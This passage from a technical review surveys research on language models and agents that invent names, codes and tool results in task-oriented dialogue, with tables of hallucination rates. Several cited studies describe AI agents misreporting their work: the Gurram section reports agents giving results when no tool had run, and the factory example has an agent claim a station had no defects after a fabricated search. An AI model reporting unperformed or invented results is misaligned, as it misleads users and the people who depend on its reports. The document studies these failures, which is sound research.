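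Most current language models have neither a copy distribution nor a gate. They compute a single distribution over a vocabulary of word pieces, which can spell any name in the prompt, and the copying happens inside the network. Some attention components find the relevant earlier position and raise the output score of the token there. One well-known kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If the prompt contains "Blue Lantern" and the model has just generated "Blue", the induction head raises the score of "Lantern". CopyNet's selective read had a similar purpose, but language models learn this behaviour in pretraining.

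Names from the prompt and names from memory therefore compete in the same softmax. Suppose a reply begins with a restaurant's name. Memory gives "Siam" a score of 4, and attention to the KB record gives "Blue" a score of 5. If all other tokens have negligible probability, "Blue" has a probability of 0.73. If the record is buried in a long prompt and "Blue" scores only 3, the probability of "Blue" drops to 0.27. The model has no gate for a disentangle loss to act on, so training has to change the relative scores in another way.

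In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared six models on 839 questions from the RAGTruth dataset and found that those which copied more from their context hallucinated less. This was only a correlation, so they tested the idea by training models to prefer answers that reuse the wording of their context.

Coverage and density measure how much an answer copies from its context. Coverage is the share of the answer that consists of copied fragments. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the length of the answer, so longer fragments count more. "Blue Lantern is at 12 Mill Road" has seven words. If the context contains "Blue Lantern" and "12 Mill Road" but not "is at", coverage is (2 + 3) / 7 = 0.71 and density is (4 + 9) / 7 = 1.86. "Copper Pot is at 12 Mill Road" gets the same scores if "Copper Pot" is also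 in the context, even if the address belongs to Blue Lantern. The measures can therefore reveal an invented name, but not a name combined with another record's address.

To make training data, Long and colleagues prompted a model for several answers to each question. Three of the prompts encourage copying. One lets the model only reorder sentences from the context, another also lets it add short links between them, and a third has it revise its answer until it copies enough. After filtering the answers for accuracy, relevance and fluency, they trained on pairs of a better and a worse answer using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better answer more probable. The training set had only 365 questions.

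In the main tests, the context contradicts what the model has learned, and the correct answer is the one in the context. This resembles a KB that lists Blue Lantern when the model learned Siam Garden in training. On FaithEval, accuracy with Llama-3-8B was 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for Context-DPO, which trained on 18,000 examples. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 89.3% and 77.1%. The largest gain, from 68.1% to 92.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, is less informative because none of the competing methods in that comparison involved training.

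FaithEval somewhat favours the new method because 241 of its questions were in the training set, although Long and colleagues removed them from the test. ConFiQA is a stricter test of whether the behaviour transfers. Their Llama-3-8B model scored between 80.9% and 86.8% on ConFiQA's three parts, 5 to 9 points above the best competitor that had not trained on ConFiQA. Context-DPO, which had trained on it, scored higher.

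They also compared the model's token probabilities with and without the context. Training had changed the model's confidence in what it had memorised but left its representation of the context largely unchanged. The disentangle loss also works mainly by reducing the weight on memorised names. All of these tests use questions about passages of text, so they do not measure whether the model would pick the right row from a table of similar restaurants.

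### Restricted choices in tool calls

Current dialogue systems often query the KB through a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. An invented name in the arguments can therefore cause an error before the model writes any reply. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent for a simulated aircraft factory that was asked about defects at the bonding station. The station's identifier was S4, but the agent searched for "BOND-1" and found nothing. It then reported that the station had no defects, although the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

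Chethan measured how often this happens with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, in simulations of five kinds of factory and a warehouse. The model made 72 tool calls in which it could write any text as an identifier, and another 72 in which the tool's definition listed the valid identifiers and the software accepted nothing else.

| Condition | Fabricated identifier | Empty result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
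| Any text | 31 (43%) | 27 (38%) | 14 (19%) |
| Valid identifiers only | 0 | 0 | 72 (100%) |

The rate of 43% has a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 55%. The true rate may be even higher, because the two papers on this experiment describe the empty results inconsistently. The table counts them as separate calls with valid queries, but the text attributes them to fabricated identifiers. If they are separate calls and also came from fabricated identifiers, the model fabricated identifiers in 58 of the 72 calls, or 81%.

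A companion paper, *Template-as-Ontology* (Chethan, 2026), sorts the 31 fabrications by type. Eighteen were sensible descriptions, such as "Bonding-Station" for S4, and nine were generic labels like "Line-1". The other four imitated the factory's codes, for example "SUP-TORAY-02" where the real code was "SUP-CF-TORAY-01". Of the 14 correct calls, 11 needed no identifier, and the other three reused one from earlier in the conversation.

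The model could hardly have done better, since nothing in its input identified the bonding station as S4. The experiment compares a model that has the list with one that does not, so it cannot show how much the restriction adds beyond putting the list in the prompt. Chethan acknowledges that the experiment does not test a model that has the list but no restriction. Such a model might copy the right identifier nearly every time.

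The restriction does guarantee that no model can search for a station that does not exist, as long as the software checks each identifier against the list before running the call. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) argues for checking the tool's name and arguments on every call, because methods that help a model choose the right tool assume that the call names a real one. The software can also return the valid options when it rejects a call. In Chethan's system, an agent that tries "BOND-1" gets back the list S1 to S6 and can then call the tool with S4.

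The guarantee covers only whether the identifier exists. The model could still choose S3, or make a correct call and then misstate the result in its reply. The list also has to change when the KB changes. When Chethan switched the simulation from aircraft to pharmaceuticals, the software kept the old list in memory and rejected three valid codes.

Most of these factories had only six stations, but a complete list of restaurants or medical terms may be too long to include. The usual solution is to search first and restrict the choice to the results. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to label phrases in hospital records with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts.

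When the models wrote the codes from memory, between 11% and 19% of the codes did not exist. Most of these could never have existed, because their last digit, a check on the others, was wrong. Another 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct codes were real but retired. When the models instead chose from five candidates that a search had found, GPT-5.2 produced no nonexistent codes and the two Claude models produced one each. Those two errors were presumably possible because the models were instructed to choose one of the candidates but no program enforced it.

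The codes were still not necessarily right. In the closest comparison, in which the models also had to find the phrases themselves, precision fell from about 70% when they produced codes from memory to 16–20% when they chose from the five candidates. If the search misses the right code, the model can only choose a wrong one or none. Another accuracy score, which gives rare concepts as much weight as common ones, rose from 5–9% to 12–15%, so the net effect is unclear. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used its software to label the test data. They also did not try to tune the search. The finding that nonexistent codes nearly disappeared is firmer, because anyone can check a code against the published list.

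## Direct evidence on invented names

Entity F1 counts recommending a closed restaurant and recommending a real but unsuitable one as the same error, so the F1 gains from copying and from the disentangle loss do not show how often a model invents a name. Measuring that requires comparing the names in the replies with the KB. Raghu and colleagues published enough material to do this for a few replies, and later studies have counted unsupported content on a larger scale.

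### Sorting BoSsNet's sample replies

Raghu and colleagues print seven dialogues, each with the outputs of four models. One model can only generate, another adds a plain copy mechanism, and Mem2Seq and BoSsNet copy from a memory. Only BoSsNet was trained with the disentangle loss.

The table sorts the 28 outputs by their main error. "Invented" means the output contains at least one value found in neither the printed records nor the dialogue.

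| What the user wants | Unseen entities | No copying | Plain copying | Mem2Seq | BoSsNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address of a Thai restaurant in Bangkok | All | Invented | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Another Vietnamese restaurant in Tokyo | All | Invented | Omitted | Wrong | Right |
| Korean meal for five in Beijing | All | Invented | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Address of a Pizza Hut | None | Invented | Omitted | Invented | Right |
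| Address and postcode of Prezzo | Half | Invented | Invented | Invented | Right |
| The quicker of two tea shops | None | Invented | Omitted | Omitted | Wrong |
| Current weather in Pittsburgh | Half | Invented | Omitted | Omitted | Wrong |

In the Bangkok dialogue, the model without copying gives the address of a Spanish restaurant in London, which it must have learned in training. The three copying models all give the address of a different Thai restaurant in Bangkok. Both addresses are wrong, but a user in Bangkok would notice the London address at once and might travel to the Bangkok one.

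The model that cannot copy invents a value in all seven dialogues. The 21 outputs of the copying models contain only three inventions, but also seven wrong entities and six omissions, and only five are right. This suggests that copying may turn many invented entities into wrong or missing ones. BoSsNet makes three errors here, all with real values rather than invented ones. For example, when a user asks on a Monday for the current weather in Pittsburgh, it reports Sunday's weather.

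The three cases in which copying models invented values all come from CamRest. Mem2Seq gives the Pizza Hut a false address and phone number, and in the Prezzo dialogue it offers a postcode that is not in the record. The plain copying model invents a phone number in the same dialogue. Both models can still generate words, so the ability to copy did not stop them from using remembered values. However, if they had access to more records than the paper prints, some of these values would be wrong entities instead of invented ones.

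These dialogues are illustrations, so they don't show how often each error occurs. Five of the seven also contain unseen entities, and in three of those every entity is unseen. A model limited to its training vocabulary can only name something invented in those three, so three of its seven failures were practically certain in advance. Even if the dialogues were a random sample, zero inventions in seven replies would be compatible with a true rate as high as 35%.

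The examples also do not isolate the effect of the loss. Raghu and colleagues write that without the loss, "the model sometimes learns to generate KB words", but they do not count these cases.

### Counts in dialogue about a knowledge graph

By 2022, researchers had done little work on invented entities in end-to-end task-oriented systems. More evidence exists for open-domain dialogue. People have labelled replies from models trained on OpenDialKG, a dataset that pairs conversations with a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts similar to KB triples.

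Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, trained GPT-2 on this dataset and collected 200 replies for each of four decoding methods. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, while beam search compares several partial replies. Nucleus sampling, used with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, draws each token at random from the smallest set whose combined probability reaches the threshold. Two crowdworkers checked each reply against the facts and classified errors as extrinsic (unsupported content) or intrinsic (misused facts).

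| Decoding method | Extrinsic (%) | Intrinsic (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 18.8 | 2.3 | 21.1 |
| Beam search | 17.1 | 3.5 | 20.6 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 26.6 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Nucleus, 0.5 | 27.3 | 9.6 | 36.9 |

Extrinsic errors made up 74% to 89% of the total. More than half of them involved text similar to what the reply should have contained, such as a related name, which makes them hard to spot. In 1% to 3% of replies, an extrinsic error followed from a hallucinated entity earlier in the conversation. A dialogue system that copies an entity it had invented earlier in the conversation would make the same kind of error.

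Random sampling raised the total by at least ten points. Comparing a copying model with a generating model would therefore mean little if they used different decoding methods. The totals for the two sampling thresholds differ by about five points, which could be due to chance with 200 replies each.

Das and colleagues treat an entity as extrinsic if it lies outside the part of the graph around the current topic. A film listed elsewhere in the graph would therefore count as extrinsic, although a search of the whole graph would find it.

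The entity precision figures in *RHO (ρ)* give a rate of unsupported entities, which is close to a direct measure of invention. Human judges separately labelled replies from four of the systems. The last two columns of the table each include replies that had both kinds of hallucination.

| System | Unsupported entities (%) | Extrinsic, replies (%) | Intrinsic, replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.4 | not reported | not reported |
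| GPT-2 with refinement | 4.4 | 18.7 | 9.3 |
| BART | 3.0 | not reported | not reported |
| BART with refinement | 3.6 | 15.7 | 9.7 |
| RHO without re-ranking | 1.7 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| RHO | 1.5 | 10.7 | 8.3 |

The refinement step comes from *Neural Path Hunter*. After the model writes a reply, a classifier marks doubtful entities and a retriever replaces them with entities from the graph. RHO, which uses BART, instead adds graph information to the vectors of the names in its input. It then generates several replies and picks the one that best fits a path through the graph.

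Replacing doubtful names cut GPT-2's rate of unsupported entities by almost half but did not help BART, which already had a lower rate. Switching from GPT-2 to BART lowered the rate more than replacing doubtful names did.

RHO's extrinsic error rate was eight points lower than refined GPT-2's, but its intrinsic error rate was only one point lower. The percentages are consistent with 300 judgements per system, so eight points would be about 24 judgements. Access to the right names seems to reduce invention but do little to stop the model from attaching those names to the wrong facts. BoSsNet's sample replies suggest the same pattern.

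The rates are much higher for replies than for entities, partly because one reply can name several entities and a single unsupported statement makes the whole reply count as hallucinated. The judges could also flag errors that a name recogniser may miss, such as saying a film came out in 2004 when the supplied facts give no year.

In one example, GPT-2 gets a name wrong even with refinement. The supplied fact is that Judy Davis starred in *The Ref*, but the model replies that the actor starred in "The Referendum and The Golden Compass". "The Referendum" looks like an extension of the correct title, an error a model can easily make when it writes names in word pieces. The human reference also includes a film absent from the supplied facts, *My Brilliant Career*. Training on such replies teaches a model to add names from elsewhere, as does training on outdated restaurant recommendations.

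### Language models in restaurant and travel dialogues

*Are you a Good Assistant?* (Labruna, Brenna and colleagues, 2024) reports up to 59% misalignment between a language model and its knowledge base (KB). Llama 3 8B played both a tourist and the assistant, a Cambridge information service. The assistant's prompt contained 70 restaurants, drawn at random from the 110 in MultiWOZ, and an instruction to rely strictly on them. GPT-4o then judged 656 replies that referred to the KB, taken from 262 dialogues.

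GPT-4o judged whether each reply was aligned, meaning it did not contradict the knowledge base (KB), and whether it was grounded, meaning it added nothing from outside the KB.

| Result | Replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Aligned | 41.5 |
| Grounded | 38.3 |
| Both | 26.4 |

The 59% is the share of replies that were not aligned, so it measures contradictions. The share of ungrounded replies, 62%, is a closer measure of invention, but it includes any unsupported detail. In one dialogue, a user wants British food in the north, and the assistant suggests Two Two, a real restaurant in the KB that serves French food. The assistant also says the menu includes comfort food and seasonal specials. The reply is both not aligned and ungrounded, even though it doesn't invent a restaurant.

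About 47% of replies must have failed both tests, since 58.5% were not aligned, 61.7% were not grounded and 73.7% failed at least one. The two labels therefore do not cleanly separate wrong entities from invented ones.

The replies also averaged about 125 tokens, which gave the assistant many opportunities to add unsupported details. The prompt told it to make up a random reservation number once it had found a restaurant. Such a number cannot be in the KB, so GPT-4o may have marked some replies as ungrounded because the assistant followed its instructions.

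GPT-4o was only moderately reliable as a judge. Labruna and colleagues compared its labels with human ones for 30 dialogues, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 for alignment and 0.49 for grounding. When GPT-4o judged whole dialogues instead of single turns, the values were only 0.15 and 0.06.

The most useful clue about invented names comes from comparing two groups of dialogues. When the user's instructions had led to a booking in the original MultiWOZ conversation, 58.5% of the replies were ungrounded, compared with 71.6% when they had not. Labruna and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama offering restaurants that are missing from the KB when none of the listed ones fits the request. Some of these restaurants may exist in Cambridge, in which case their names probably came from the model's training data. Labruna and colleagues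 do not report how many replies contained such a name.

*Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains* (Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, 2024) examined a pipeline instead. ChatGPT performed each module's task on 500 MultiWOZ samples, 100 each for restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions. Three people labelled every output as hallucinated or not, and the majority label was used.

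| Module | Hallucinated outputs | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the domain | 30 | 6.0 |
| Tracking the user's request | 85 | 17.0 |
| Choosing the system's action | 144 | 28.8 |
| Writing the reply | 88 | 17.6 |

If errors in the four modules were independent, about 46% of turns would pass through the pipeline without a hallucination. In practice, errors may cluster in difficult conversations, which would raise that percentage.

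These rates include many errors other than invented names. Pan and colleagues give one real example of a ChatGPT error for each module, and none contains an invented name. In one, ChatGPT chooses "attraction" for a user who wants a taxi. In another, it records Kettle's Yard, a gallery already mentioned in the conversation, as an area of town.

The example for choosing an action is closer to the problem of invented names. The database has no Middle Eastern restaurant that fits the request, but ChatGPT decides to recommend Middle Eastern food. Pan and colleagues call this a fabricated restaurant recommendation, although the output does not name a restaurant. The next module would have no real name to use in a reply that carries out this action. As in the Llama study, the risk appears when the search finds nothing. Copying does not help in that case, because the correct reply is that no restaurant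 matches.

On the 500 real ChatGPT replies, GPT-4 classified 77.1% correctly and a small model trained to detect hallucinations classified 81.4% correctly. Both were less accurate than a detector that always answered "not hallucinated", which would have scored 82.4%.

### Replies written after a tool call

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that look up facts with tools. It examines replies written after the model has received the tool's output, so any error arises when the model turns that output into a sentence, not because it called the wrong tool.

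They define four kinds of error. Suppose the tool has returned only Blue Lantern's record:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer mismatch | The reply contradicts the output. | Blue Lantern is at 7 Bridge Lane. |
| Overgeneration | The reply adds unsupported information. | Blue Lantern is popular with students. |
| Missing tool | The reply refers to an action that no available tool can perform. | Shall I book you a taxi? (There is no taxi tool.) |
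| Undergeneration | The reply leaves out relevant information. | The user asked for the address but did not get it. |

Most of the dataset consists of artificial errors, but Ivanov and colleagues also collected 9,163 natural replies from four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3.5, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Two language models judged each reply. GPT-4o then reviewed every reply that both had flagged and a random 15% of those on which they disagreed.

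This process identified 2,155 hallucinated replies, or 23.5%. The categories divide them as follows:

| Main error | Share of hallucinated replies (%) | Share of all replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undergeneration | 32.7 | 7.7 |
| Overgeneration | 29.8 | 7.0 |
| Missing tool | 23.3 | 5.5 |
| Answer mismatch | 14.2 | 3.3 |

The true rate may be higher, because GPT-4o did not review most of the disagreements, and Ivanov and colleagues do not explain how they treated those it did not review. They also do not give separate rates for the four models, so one weak model could account for much of the total.

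An invented name could fall into several categories. If a model replaces Blue Lantern with Siam Garden, the error is an answer mismatch, but if it offers Siam Garden as an additional choice, the error is overgeneration. The judges of the natural replies received a different definition of "missing tool", which covered any factual content that the tool's output did not support, so an additional restaurant could belong there too.

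The three categories other than undergeneration cover 15.8% of all replies. By these labels, an invented name was the main error in at most about one reply in six, and probably far fewer, since these categories also include false prices, unsupported advice and offers of unavailable services. The change in definition also weakens Ivanov and colleagues' claim that their artificial errors have roughly the same distribution as natural ones.

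Their tests of detectors measured whether a program could find the exact words at fault. A predicted passage counted as correct only if it overlapped closely with the labelled one. These are the F1 scores:

| Detector | All three kinds | Answer mismatch | Overgeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 65.8 | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| Kimi 2.6, instructions only | 67.8 | 56.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on errors in answers from passages | 44.3 | 22.1 | 54.8 |
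| Qwen3.5 2B, trained on this dataset | 79.0 | 71.8 | 83.5 |

A small model trained on suitable examples did better than much larger models given only instructions. The same model did much worse when trained on answers based on ordinary passages. Contradicted values were the hardest errors to find for every detector in the table. An added sentence often stands out, but a false address can look exactly like a real one, so the detector has to compare it with the right field.

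The scores may overstate how well detectors work on natural replies. While preparing the data, Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of the "missing tool" examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", and that two other categories could be identified by answer length. They corrected both faults, but edited replies may contain other patterns that a trained detector can exploit.

### Agents that never make the call

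An agent can also invent results without consulting any record. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 agents, mainly on simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks, and counted how often they reported a result even though no tool had run. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o, 18.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had only 50 runs each, so GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

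The software around the models caused much of the problem. It allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in one output, then accepted the answer without running the tool. Of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran, 462 followed this pattern. Qwen2.5 14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software but in 93.5% with its own function-calling format. The percentages therefore reflect both the model and the software. Rejecting answers given before the tool has run should prevent most of these cases.

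The study also shows that an ordinary evaluation can easily miss invented details. Gurram wrote a program that checks whether the agent called the right tools and whether its answer agrees with their output. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed this check in 5.6% of runs, but it passed a simpler check, based on matching words from a reference text, in 63.4%. An answer with a made-up temperature for Mumbai passed the simpler check if it mentioned Mumbai.

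People made similar mistakes when they saw only a description of the task. The program's judgments differed from the majority vote of three annotators on 18 answers. In eight of these, the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool. Raters can detect an invented value only if they see the record, as the raters of the BoSsNet replies did.

In another experiment, the software secretly changed one argument of the agent's first tool call. Changing London to Manchester, for example, gave the agent a real record for the wrong city. In runs where the altered call worked, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents rarely repeated the call to correct the mismatch. An agent that copies the temperature for Manchester has not invented it, but a user who asked about London still gets a wrong answer.

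These counts come from small open models and commercial models that newer ones have replaced, not from the strongest models of late 2026. Few of the tasks closely resemble customer service. The rates should therefore not be applied to a current assistant that books restaurants or answers questions about orders.

### How close the evidence comes to a direct test

A direct test would train the same dialogue model with and without copying, or with and without an extra loss, and count the invented names in its replies. Neither these later counts nor the earlier experiments by Raghu and colleagues, Tan and colleagues or Wang and colleagues did this. Four comparisons come closest:

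| Comparison | Difference between the systems | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoSsNet with and without the disentangle loss | The loss | Matched replies, BLEU and entity F1 | No count of invented names |
| GPT-2 with and without the copy layer | The copy layer | Precision of the information supplied | Wrong and invented values count alike |
| State trackers in *Know Thy Strengths* | Copying or generating, and other features | Predicted names absent from the dialogue | Different models, and no written replies |
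| GPT-2 with and without refinement in *RHO (ρ)* | Replacement of doubtful names after writing | Unsupported entities | Not a copy mechanism, and open-domain dialogue |

The BoSsNet comparison best isolates the effect of the loss, and its results on unseen values make it likely that the loss prevents some inventions. On the first bAbI task, for instance, a model that fails to copy an unseen cuisine into a database call has to write something else. In the printed example, the model without copying fills all four positions with values that the user never mentioned. But a failed call could also repeat or omit a word, as Mem2Seq's does, so we can't tell from the drop in accuracy how many values were invented.

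When Raghu and colleagues replaced half of the CamRest entities with unseen ones, the share of replies that human raters found useful fell from 46% to 26% for the model without copying and from 51% to 35% for Mem2Seq. BoSsNet's share rose from 77% to 80%. Something in BoSsNet's design clearly helped it cope with new names, but it may not be the loss function, because the ratings cover the whole model.

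The refinement experiment uses the more suitable measure, the rate of unsupported entities. Taking names from a source after generation nearly halved that rate in one model but did not reduce it in another. A test of copying in restaurant dialogue could use the same measure, with the decoding method held constant. It would need about 550 stated entities from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%, and somewhat more if errors within a dialogue are related, as they often are.
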